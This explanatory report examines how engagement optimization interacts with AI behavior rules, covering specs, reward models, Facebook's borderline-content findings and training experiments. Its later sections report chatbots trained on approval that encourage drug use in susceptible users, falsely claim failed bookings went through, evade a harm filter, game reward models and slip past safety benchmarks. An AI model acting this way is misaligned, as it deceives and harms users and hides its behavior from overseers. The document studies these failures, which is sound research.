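# Engagement optimization and the written behavior rules of AI products

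## The claim and how it can be tested

Engagement optimization means choosing or training a product to raise some measure of its use, such as how often people return, how long they stay, how many messages they send or how often they click a thumbs-up. Some companies that make AI chatbots do this and also write behavior rules, which are public or internal statements of what an AI product should, may or must not do. The claim is that commercial pressure and model training both push a product toward the most engaging behavior its rules allow. If this is right, a chatbot will tend to end up at the limit of what its rules allow, and where a company sets that limit will largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

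### What behavior rules look like

A specification, or spec, is a long document of behavior rules that a company uses to train and judge a model. Anthropic calls its spec a constitution. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, and nobody who uses or builds on the model can override them. Only OpenAI can set system-level rules, for example to treat teenagers differently. Instructions from developers (businesses that build products on the model) rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version with one organized around five values and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

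Much of the detail is in documents that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI warns that its public text may not include everything. Staff and contractors use internal content standards to decide which answers to accept, reject or rewrite. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and mentions guidelines that annotators (people who rate and edit answers) follow when rewriting weak ones.

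A system prompt is text that the company places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it requires no retraining, so a company can do it overnight. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it did this one Sunday in April 2025 to reduce flattery after a ChatGPT update. Usage policies, by contrast, bind customers, so a customer's violation is not evidence of how the chatbot itself behaves.

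*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually aims the spec zero to three months ahead of its models' present behavior, so the company does not present it as a description of what the models already do. The paper also describes one section of the spec as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because of the word "non-beneficial", someone has to judge which time on the site benefits the user, and they cannot do that from usage figures.

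### How companies train, compare and release a chatbot

Engineers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The considerations OpenAI lists include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users. Each signal has a weight that affects the model's answers. Behavior rules are therefore one consideration among several at this stage, and a strong enough approval signal can outweigh them.

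Some signals come from a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Meta needs one because nobody can calculate how a small change inside a chatbot affects how many days people open the app. Nie and colleagues describe a substitute in which annotators compare two replies to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score r and treats the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73 percent chance. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which widens the gap in favor of the replies annotators chose. Meta then trains the chatbot to write replies that score higher. Meta also built models that predict users' own reactions. To help select training examples, it used predictions of whether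 a user would send another message within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

A finished candidate goes into an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares how the groups behave. Meta typically gives each version a tenth of the traffic and reads the result after a week. Seven of the eight versions it released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement over the baseline. The best version raised breadth (roughly, how many days people use the product) by 8.8 percent and depth (how much they use it, if they use it at all) by 19.4 percent. OpenAI also runs small A/B tests, after offline tests, safety checks and informal trials by staff.

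Randomly assigning users to groups makes engagement comparisons informative. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a chatbot for data questions, instead compares an old version in July with a new one in October. The share of users who came back exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October, but the time of year may account for part of the difference.

The declared goal of Meta's process is engagement, and safety rules act as a filter around it. Training includes safety examples, but the more obvious safeguards come later. Classifiers reject unsafe prompts and replies during conversations, and Meta releases a new model only after automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. This is very nearly the arrangement the claim supposes, in which a company raises a metric as far as it can within limits on how it does so.

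### What the usual measures miss

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Day-7 retention | Users who return seven days after their first visit | Why they return; a person whose problem is solved counts as a loss |
| Active days | Days on which a user does anything at all | The difference between one question and a whole night |
| Session length | Minutes from opening to closing | Idle time, and time lost to bad answers |
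| Messages sent | Everything a user writes | Repeated attempts after a wrong answer; distress |
| Continuation | Whether the user writes again soon | The value of an answer that finishes the matter |
| Thumbs-up | Clicks of approval | Everyone who does not click, and later regret |

Some of these gaps are technical, and researchers correct for them. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, capped each session at 120 minutes because people leave an app open and walk away. Meta's depth measure averages use over the people who used the product during the week, so it can rise when a change drives away light users. Checking breadth as well guards against this error.

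Other gaps have no such fix. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers people who fell into delusions while talking to chatbots, some over tens of thousands of messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was predicted to run more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and romance may simply be more likely to come up in long conversations. Still, it shows that message counts can rise when people are being harmed as well as when they are enjoying themselves.

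Approval clicks have their own bias. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks or good night, so training a model on these clicks teaches it to favor flattery. This fault is called sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. People also tend to skip the button after a clarifying question, which teaches the model to answer at length when it should ask for clarification.

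The volume of use can mislead even as a forecast of later use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people on a content platform came back sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.2 hours when sessions were split at five minutes. But heavy, shallow browsing was often a poor sign of retention once the analysis controlled for how much content people had seen. No usage measure captures the outcomes that Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recommend companies pursue in *Position*, such as less regret or steady progress toward a person's goals. Those outcomes appear days or weeks after the conversation, and platforms seldom follow up.

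### The commercial route and the optimization route

On the commercial route, the pressure comes from people, who choose the target, decide which version to release, and write the rules. Meta's team states that its goal is to improve engagement breadth and depth. Evidence for this route is anything that shows what the people in charge knew and wanted, such as memos, launch decisions and successive drafts of a rule.

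The optimization route does not require any such intention. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including habits that nobody requested and that the engineers may be trying to remove. In one small example, Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly raise the score. Over 120 training steps, the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the chatbot copied and amplified the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Evidence for this route comes from experiments that vary the reward and hold the rest of the training fixed.

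In a real product, deliberate choices and unintended effects combine, as when developers choose to train on thumbs-up data without deciding what the model will learn from it. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention goals reinforce the short-term signals already present in training. The distinction still matters for remedies, because even a charity with no interest in revenue could end up with a flattering chatbot if it trained the model on users' approval.

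Training for engagement can also fail to increase it. The reward model scored the replies of Meta's twelfth version higher 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from user traffic, but with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. The chatbot had learned to get high scores in regions where the reward model was unreliable, and Meta afterwards resolved to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65 percent. Optimization therefore moves a chatbot toward the behavior the reward model scores highest, which may be quite different from the most engaging behavior.

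### The constrained-maximum argument

Suppose a rule limits how far a chatbot may go in some engaging behavior, such as flirtation. If engagement keeps rising up to that limit, the most engaging behavior the rule permits is at the limit.

If engagement is E(x) = 10x − 5x², its slope is 10 − 10x, so engagement rises to 5 at x = 1 and then falls. Under a rule that x ≤ 0.6, a product that maximizes engagement stops at x = 0.6, where E = 4.2 and the slope is still 4. That slope measures the incentive to loosen the rule. Raising the limit to 0.7, for example, would increase engagement to 4.55.

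Now suppose that flirtation also loses the company some of its users' trust, and that this loss is worth 5x² in the same units. The net value is then 10x − 10x², its slope is 10 − 20x, and the peak moves to x = 0.5. The limit of 0.6 no longer affects the best point, which would stay at 0.5 even if the company raised the limit to 0.9 or abolished it. For a general loss of cx², the peak lies at 5/(5 + c), which is below 0.6 when c exceeds 10/3.

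A loss of trust restrains the product only if the company takes it into account. A seven-day test does not detect a loss that builds up over months. A company that picks versions by such tests is maximizing E alone and will stop at 0.6, although 0.5 would serve its own interests slightly better (2.5 against 2.4). Whether real engagement curves still rise where the rule cuts them off is an empirical question. Facebook found that engagement with posts did rise near its policy line.

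The argument assumes that everyone knows where the limit is. A rule against excessive flattery doesn't specify how much is excessive, so a cautious company will stay well within the rule and a careless one will break it without meaning to. Replies also vary. If the limit on flirtation is 0.6, a chatbot that averages 0.6, with as much variation above as below, will break the rule about half the time. To keep breaches rare, the average has to be below the limit.

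The claim also assumes that the product stays within the rule, but in training a rule is often just a weighted penalty. Suppose going past 0.6 reduces reward by 2 points per unit of excess. Engagement is still rising at a rate of 4 at that point, so reward peaks beyond the rule, at x = 0.8. Holding the product at 0.6 takes a penalty rate of at least 4. With a weaker penalty, the same pressure for engagement leads the product to break the rule instead of staying at its edge.

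The last assumption is that behavior has one dimension. A real chatbot's behavior has many, so a cap on flirtation doesn't limit warmth, claims of feeling or unprompted pictures. A version of Meta's chatbots that could send pictures unasked, among other changes, gained a further 2.1 percent in breadth. When a rule limits one behavior, optimization pressure can shift to another. This is close to what scholars of tax avoidance call creative compliance, which is conduct that meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. OpenAI's 2025 spec tries to prevent this by instructing the model to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

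### Qualities that the target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the case with many dimensions. A person cares about L qualities of the world but gives a machine a target that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The qualities compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. The paper's first theorem states that if the optimization settles, every quality missing from the target ends up at its floor. If a missing quality were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in the target and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

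Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer equally values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the target includes only revenue and engagement quality. If no quantity can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximizing the target instead gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their plot, total value rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly.

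In this model, a behavior rule raises the minimum level of the quality it protects. If a rule sets a minimum for users' well-being, the theorem predicts that well-being will end up at exactly that minimum. It also predicts that qualities no rule protects will fall to their lowest possible level.

The severity depends on the case, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that a quality at its floor may do no harm. Their second theorem applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and when some quality missing from the target has a low enough floor. Under those conditions, any fixed, incomplete target eventually leaves the person worse off than any level one chooses. A complete target would avoid the problem, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives reasons to think that nobody can write one, much as nobody can write a contract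 for every contingency.

That result depends heavily on the words "fixed" and "eventually". Companies revise their targets, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revision can keep a person better off, provided that the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. Meta's fifteen versions, with checks on emojis, preachy tone and repetitive phrases, somewhat resemble this kind of revision. But the main response measures that Meta lists all concern the replies themselves, not how users fare afterwards.

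### Four outcomes and the evidence for each

A product is well inside its rules when its behavior stops clearly short of what they allow. The best sign is that the behavior stays where it was when the company loosens a rule, as it did at x = 0.5. Test results in which engagement peaks before the limit would also be evidence, as would a record of managers rejecting a more engaging version that the rules permitted.

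A product is at the edge when its behavior lies just inside a rule and optimizing for engagement keeps it there. Being close to the limit is weak evidence of this, because the company may have written the rule to fit what the product already did. The evidence is much stronger if the behavior moves with the limit when the company changes it, especially if engagement is still rising with the behavior at the limit.

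A breach is behavior that the rules in force at the time forbade. Showing a breach requires a dated copy of the rule, a record of what the product did, and a rough estimate of how often it did so, because a single bad reply among millions and a regular pattern need different explanations. A moved line is a rule that the company loosened to allow the behavior. Showing a moved line requires two dated versions of the rule and a record of behavior that the earlier version forbids and the later one allows.

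A breach of a rule supports the claim when it makes the product more engaging and becomes more common as the reward for engagement grows. A breach is not itself edge behavior, which requires the rule to hold, and its cause may have nothing to do with engagement. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it never covers every situation, and lessons from one situation transfer poorly to another. Some breaches make a product less engaging. One of OpenAI's examples of a violation is a reply that lectures a user about ethics when the user wanted a business plan for a tobacco company.

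Changes to rules are similarly ambiguous. A company may loosen a rule because it was too strict, because users complained, or because a new product needs different treatment. Meta counted needless refusals of harmless requests as a defect and reduced them from over 20 percent to under 5 percent on user traffic, so it could reasonably loosen a rule that caused such refusals. OpenAI treats a mismatch between its models and its spec as a serious bug but allows either to be changed to fix it, so a new rule may only make accidental behavior official. Comparing two versions of a rule also doesn't show how close the product was to the old limit. A record that the company loosened the rule to gain engagement would show that the old limit was already restricting the product, because otherwise loosening it would not increase engagement.

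## Facebook's finding that engagement rises near the policy line

Social media companies faced this problem years before chatbots did. On November 15, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post titled "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement". Correspondence from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) contains the full text. In the post, Zuckerberg discussed borderline content, which comes close to breaking Facebook's rules without doing so. He wrote that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more with content, on average, as it approaches the line, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

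### What Zuckerberg published

He illustrated the claim with two graphs, which Tech Updates and Opinions' *Facebook changes algorithm to demote “borderline content” that almost violates its policy* (2018), a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes. In the first, engagement climbs up to the policy line and stops there, because Facebook removes content that crosses it. The second shows the pattern Facebook wanted, in which engagement falls as content gets more sensational, so posts just inside the line get the least.

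Neither graph has numbers on its axes, so readers can't tell whether posts near the line get 5 percent more engagement than milder ones or five times as much. Zuckerberg cited only "our research" and gave no sample size, dates or effect size. He also didn't explain how the researchers measured a post's distance from a rule.

He wrote that the pattern held for almost every category of content. Besides news, his examples were photos close to the limit on nudity, with revealing clothing or suggestive poses, and offensive posts that fell short of Facebook's definition of hate speech. Facebook aimed the remedy mainly at clickbait and misinformation. He was more cautious about groups and pages, writing only that the pattern "may apply" to them.

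Zuckerberg claimed that the pattern appears wherever the line is. To test that, Facebook would have had to move a line and check whether the peak moved too, and he described no such test. His wording fits two explanations. The simplest is that people react more to sensational content at every level, so the most sensational posts Facebook allows are also the most engaging ones it allows. Engagement would then keep rising past the line if Facebook let it, and a stricter rule would make the most engaging posts milder. The other explanation is that people are drawn to whatever is nearly forbidden, in which case a stricter rule would just make milder posts more engaging.

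### Demotion as a remedy

Some people had suggested that Facebook move the policy line. Zuckerberg thought this worth considering in some cases, but it would leave creators with the same incentive to approach the new line. Facebook instead trained AI systems to detect borderline content and showed it to fewer people, a practice called demotion.

Demoting borderline posts reduces how many people see them, and it is also meant to discourage creators from writing more of them. For the deterrent to work, distribution has to fall faster than engagement rises. Suppose a post near the line gets 1.5 times as many reactions per view as a milder post. The milder post will get more reactions in total only if Facebook shows the borderline post to fewer than two-thirds as many people. The reduction also has to be gradual, because a sudden drop at a fixed score would give creators a second line to approach.

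All of this depends on recognizing borderline content, which is hard. Zuckerberg admitted that for some types of content, Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call more than one time in ten. Of the content Facebook took down, automated systems found 96 percent of the nudity before anyone reported it, but only 52 percent of the hate speech. Speech that is close to hate speech is presumably even harder to recognize.

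Outsiders could not check whether the engagement curve actually turned downward near the policy line. Meta's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*, published in September 2021, was Facebook's first public list of what it demotes. Even then, according to Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*, Facebook's head of integrity policy declined to explain how demotion differed between types of post, "for adversarial reasons". Creators who knew the exact penalties could work out how close to the line they could go and still benefit.

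### Tests of the pattern

Outside researchers can't easily measure how close a post is to breaking one of Facebook's rules, so they have tested a related quality, toxicity. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. It hid text that a classifier predicted more than 30 percent of people would call toxic, which was about 7 percent of posts, comments and replies. Because the platforms had left this material up, most of it was probably within their rules.

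People in that group spent 9.2 percent less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27 percent fewer ads there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, so a platform that reduces toxic content when others don't may lose users' time to its competitors. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. Yet participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, which fits Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with content they dislike. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compared more toxicity with less, so their results don't show how engagement changes as posts get closer to breaking a rule.

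Other experiments are harder to interpret. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) tested a randomized feed on an Indian platform. Users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts and spent 35 percent less time on the platform, but a random feed is also worse at finding posts people like, which could also explain the drop in time. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives that promoted constructive posts, news or posts with appeal across political divides. Over six months, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

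In 2021, YouTube published the opposite conclusion from Facebook's. It reported no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and said that when it demoted salacious or tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. YouTube had as much interest in a flattering result as Facebook did, and published little more data. It also measured something different. Its raters judged whether videos were inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful. One of its main examples was that flat-earth videos get few views, but views depend partly on recommendations, and YouTube was already demoting such videos.

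The length of the test may explain some of the disagreement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It reports that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. In a similar Facebook test, a random group of users had feeds with fewer penalties for low quality, mainly for clickbait and for pages built to carry ads. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which is long enough to see the early gain but too soon to see the later loss.

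Cunningham and colleagues also warn that low quality and high engagement go together more closely among the posts people see than among all posts. A feed that ranks by both quality and predicted engagement will show a low-quality post only if its predicted engagement is high. If Facebook's researchers looked only at posts that had appeared in feeds, their curve may be too steep. Still, most of the evidence in the review is consistent with Zuckerberg's claim, including an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be of low quality. The evidence reasonably supports a short-term rise in engagement with toxic posts and clickbait, but only Zuckerberg's own statement supports the claim that the rise happens in almost every category, wherever the line is.

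### What happened to the demotion policy

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later dropped its general policy of demoting borderline content. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) shows that it stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023 and removed the whole guideline on borderline content that October, explaining that it now took "a personalized ranking approach". In July 2025 it removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content and on posts that spread suspiciously fast. Facebook still demotes suggestive photos, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images, but only "for those who prefer not to see it", according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025).

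In 2018, Zuckerberg had planned to reduce the distribution of borderline posts by default but let people turn this off. He had argued that people engage with posts they say they dislike. If Facebook inferred preferences from clicks, it would treat these people as willing viewers and stop protecting them, a mistake it would avoid by relying on settings or surveys. Either way, creators keep full reach among people who want borderline posts, which restores some of the incentive to make them.

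Some evidence suggests a commercial motive for showing more borderline content. In March 2026, MyJoyOnline carried a BBC report in which a Meta engineer recalled senior management telling him to allow more of it in feeds, including misogyny and conspiracy theories, so that Meta could keep up with TikTok. As he remembered it, they said this was because the company's share price had fallen. If he is right, managers believed the existing limit was reducing engagement, but this is one person's recollection.

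### The loosening of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta replaced its US fact-checking program with notes written by users and lifted some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). It also searched less actively for less serious violations and relied more on users to report them. Zuckerberg's stated reason was "just too many mistakes and too much censorship".

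Meta tracks violations by prevalence, an estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 0.09 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and that of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 percent. Over the same period, Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. By the second quarter, the weekly number of mistakes was down by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

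Meta had begun requiring more confidence before removing a post, which leads to fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations even if its systems judge no better than before. It also took action on less content in many areas, which left fewer chances to make a mistake. In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide figure of about one in ten. That is a much smaller improvement than 75 percent, though a worldwide error rate and a US count of mistakes aren't directly comparable.

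Meta itself blamed the second-quarter rise in violent content on its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is the best evidence that the new approach had a downside. The later figures are harder to attribute. Prevalence reached 0.19–0.20 percent in the third quarter, but Meta attributed that rise largely to new training for the reviewers who label its samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that prevalence then fell to 0.15–0.16 percent after Meta adjusted its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it was back up to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to "real world events." For comparison, Zuckerberg's 2018 post gave 0.23–0.27 percent.

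A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes because Meta made several changes at once and reported no comparison group that kept the old rules. The measure also changed. SMEX, a digital rights organization, notes that looser rules lower the number of violations because some posts no longer count. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that the harassment figure leaves out cases that reviewers can't judge without a deeper understanding of the context.

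The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the change. Threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. Both statements could be accurate, since prevalence is a share of all views and abuse of a few hundred politicians hardly affects it. The counts could also have risen because lawmakers received more comments or politics became angrier.

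More importantly, none of these figures measures engagement. They don't show whether the posts Meta newly tolerated drew more activity, or whether Meta wanted them to.

### What carries over to chatbots

A feed can only select from posts that people have written. Facebook could change how many people saw a post, but it relied on creators to respond by writing different ones. A chatbot writes its own replies, and its developer can train it directly. If training rewards replies near a limit, the chatbot can produce them for millions of users without creators having to discover what works.

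The developer can correct the chatbot just as directly, by building a version of demotion into the reward. In the earlier example, engagement was 10x − 5x² and the rule set a limit of 0.6. Suppose training also subtracts a penalty of 20(x − 0.3)² once x passes 0.3. The reward then peaks at x = 0.44, well below the limit, and engagement falls from 4.2 to about 3.4. Like Facebook, the company needs a reliable way to recognize behavior close to the limit.

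The pattern Facebook found may not hold for chatbots. Toxic posts made people curious about the comments underneath, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no comments section. Chatbot rules also cover behavior such as flattery and romantic talk, and Facebook's research can't show whether engagement with those is still rising at the limit a rule sets. Companies would have to measure that separately for each behavior.

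The problem of short tests applies more clearly to chatbots. Meta runs one-week A/B tests on its chatbots, and a test that short would have missed the loss that appeared in Facebook's two-year comparison.

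## Experiments that train models on engagement and approval

Several experiments have tested the optimization route, in which training on engagement or approval changes a chatbot's behavior without anyone intending it.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that Chai Research ran on real users of its app, which offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers started with a language model fine-tuned on novels and trained a separate reward model on how users had responded in past conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

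The team compared three versions, each with a different reward model, against one that had none, and gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days. Each reward model predicted something different about the user.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
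| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 100 users in a group would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, about 130 would be with the best one. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so which behavior counts as most engaging depends on the measure a company chooses. For approval, measured by star ratings, picking replies likely to earn at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent, while picking replies likely to earn all four had no clear effect on length.

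The experiment is good evidence that selecting for engagement works on real people. But Irvine and colleagues didn't measure harm, so it's unclear whether users stayed for better stories or for something worse. Their method also selected among the chatbot's drafts without changing the chatbot, which limited how much its behavior could change. If the chatbot writes a certain manipulative reply once in 100 tries, that reply appears among four drafts about 4 percent of the time. Selection can therefore make it at most about four times as common, a limit that doesn't apply when the chatbot itself is trained.

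### Training on approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The same kind of model played most of the simulated users, who rated conversations from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to respond more as it had in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and less as it had in the bottom sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

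The conversations covered four situations. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, asked a chatbot for advice on trying something risky, or asked one about politics. In the fourth, the chatbot tried to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere. When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the therapy chatbot started encouraging drug use and theft after only a few rounds. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and the political one agreed with extreme views. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same direction.

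Real users would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings to encouragement of harmful behavior, while the others preferred sound advice. Each user had a short profile that hinted at the difference, describing susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in that group and gave appropriate advice to everyone else.

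Nobody told the model whom to target. It could learn this from the ratings alone, in four steps:

1. The chatbot's replies vary at random, so now and then it encourages someone to go ahead with a harmful plan.
2. A susceptible user rates such a reply highly, which can put it among the thumbs-up examples. Another user rates a similar reply badly, which can put it among the thumbs-down examples.
3. Training makes encouragement more likely after profiles like the first user's and less likely after profiles like the second's.
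4. In the next round the chatbot encourages more of the susceptible users, which produces more thumbs-up examples and widens the gap.

To see why the profile matters, suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2 percent of users who are susceptible and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns 0. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would quickly remove the habit. A chatbot that encourages only susceptible users averages +0.02, which beats giving everyone sound advice. Training therefore rewards using any clue that separates the two groups. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the researchers replaced the revealing traits with a favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to use color faster than it had learned to use personality. When the opening messages gave no clue, it had to identify susceptible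 users during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

Standard tests missed most of this. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often didn't change after training. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained therapy chatbot scored the same as the original. An auditor who sampled conversations with typical users would see no problem.

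The main weakness is that all the users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would like, so the results show what training does when some approval can be exploited, but not how often real users' approval can be. Williams and colleagues also concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot was not much less harmful. It scored better on the benchmarks, though, so a company that relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

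For the second remedy, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. This filter is the closest thing in the experiment to a behavior rule that applies during training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

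The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples but left borderline ones, and training on those still taught the chatbot to behave harmfully much of the time. Most versions of the filter also only discarded harmful conversations, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for producing them. One version used them as thumbs-down examples instead, but that didn't reliably solve the problem.

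With the filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions said that hiding errors from the user counted as deception. As in the argument about behavior with many dimensions, limiting one behavior moved the pressure to another.

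In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 already-trained models hold 13,000 short conversations with a simulated user, and an AI judge scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics. Flat denial of facts never appeared, while flattering feedback was among the most common tactics. The researchers suggest that ordinary safety training penalizes blatant tactics but not subtler ones. But they didn't train any models, so they can't rule out that subtle tactics were already more common before that training.

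### Competing for customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article, but the training rewarded them only for winning an audience's votes. GPT-4o-mini played the 20 audience members, who each chose between two messages.

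El and Zou trained the model using two methods. The simpler one fine-tuned it on whichever message the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the trained model against the untrained one on new material. The table gives the results for text feedback, where a gain of 5.93 points means that the trained model won about 56 percent of the choices instead of half.

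| Task and model | Gain in points | Share of messages with each problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23%; populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |
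| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% |

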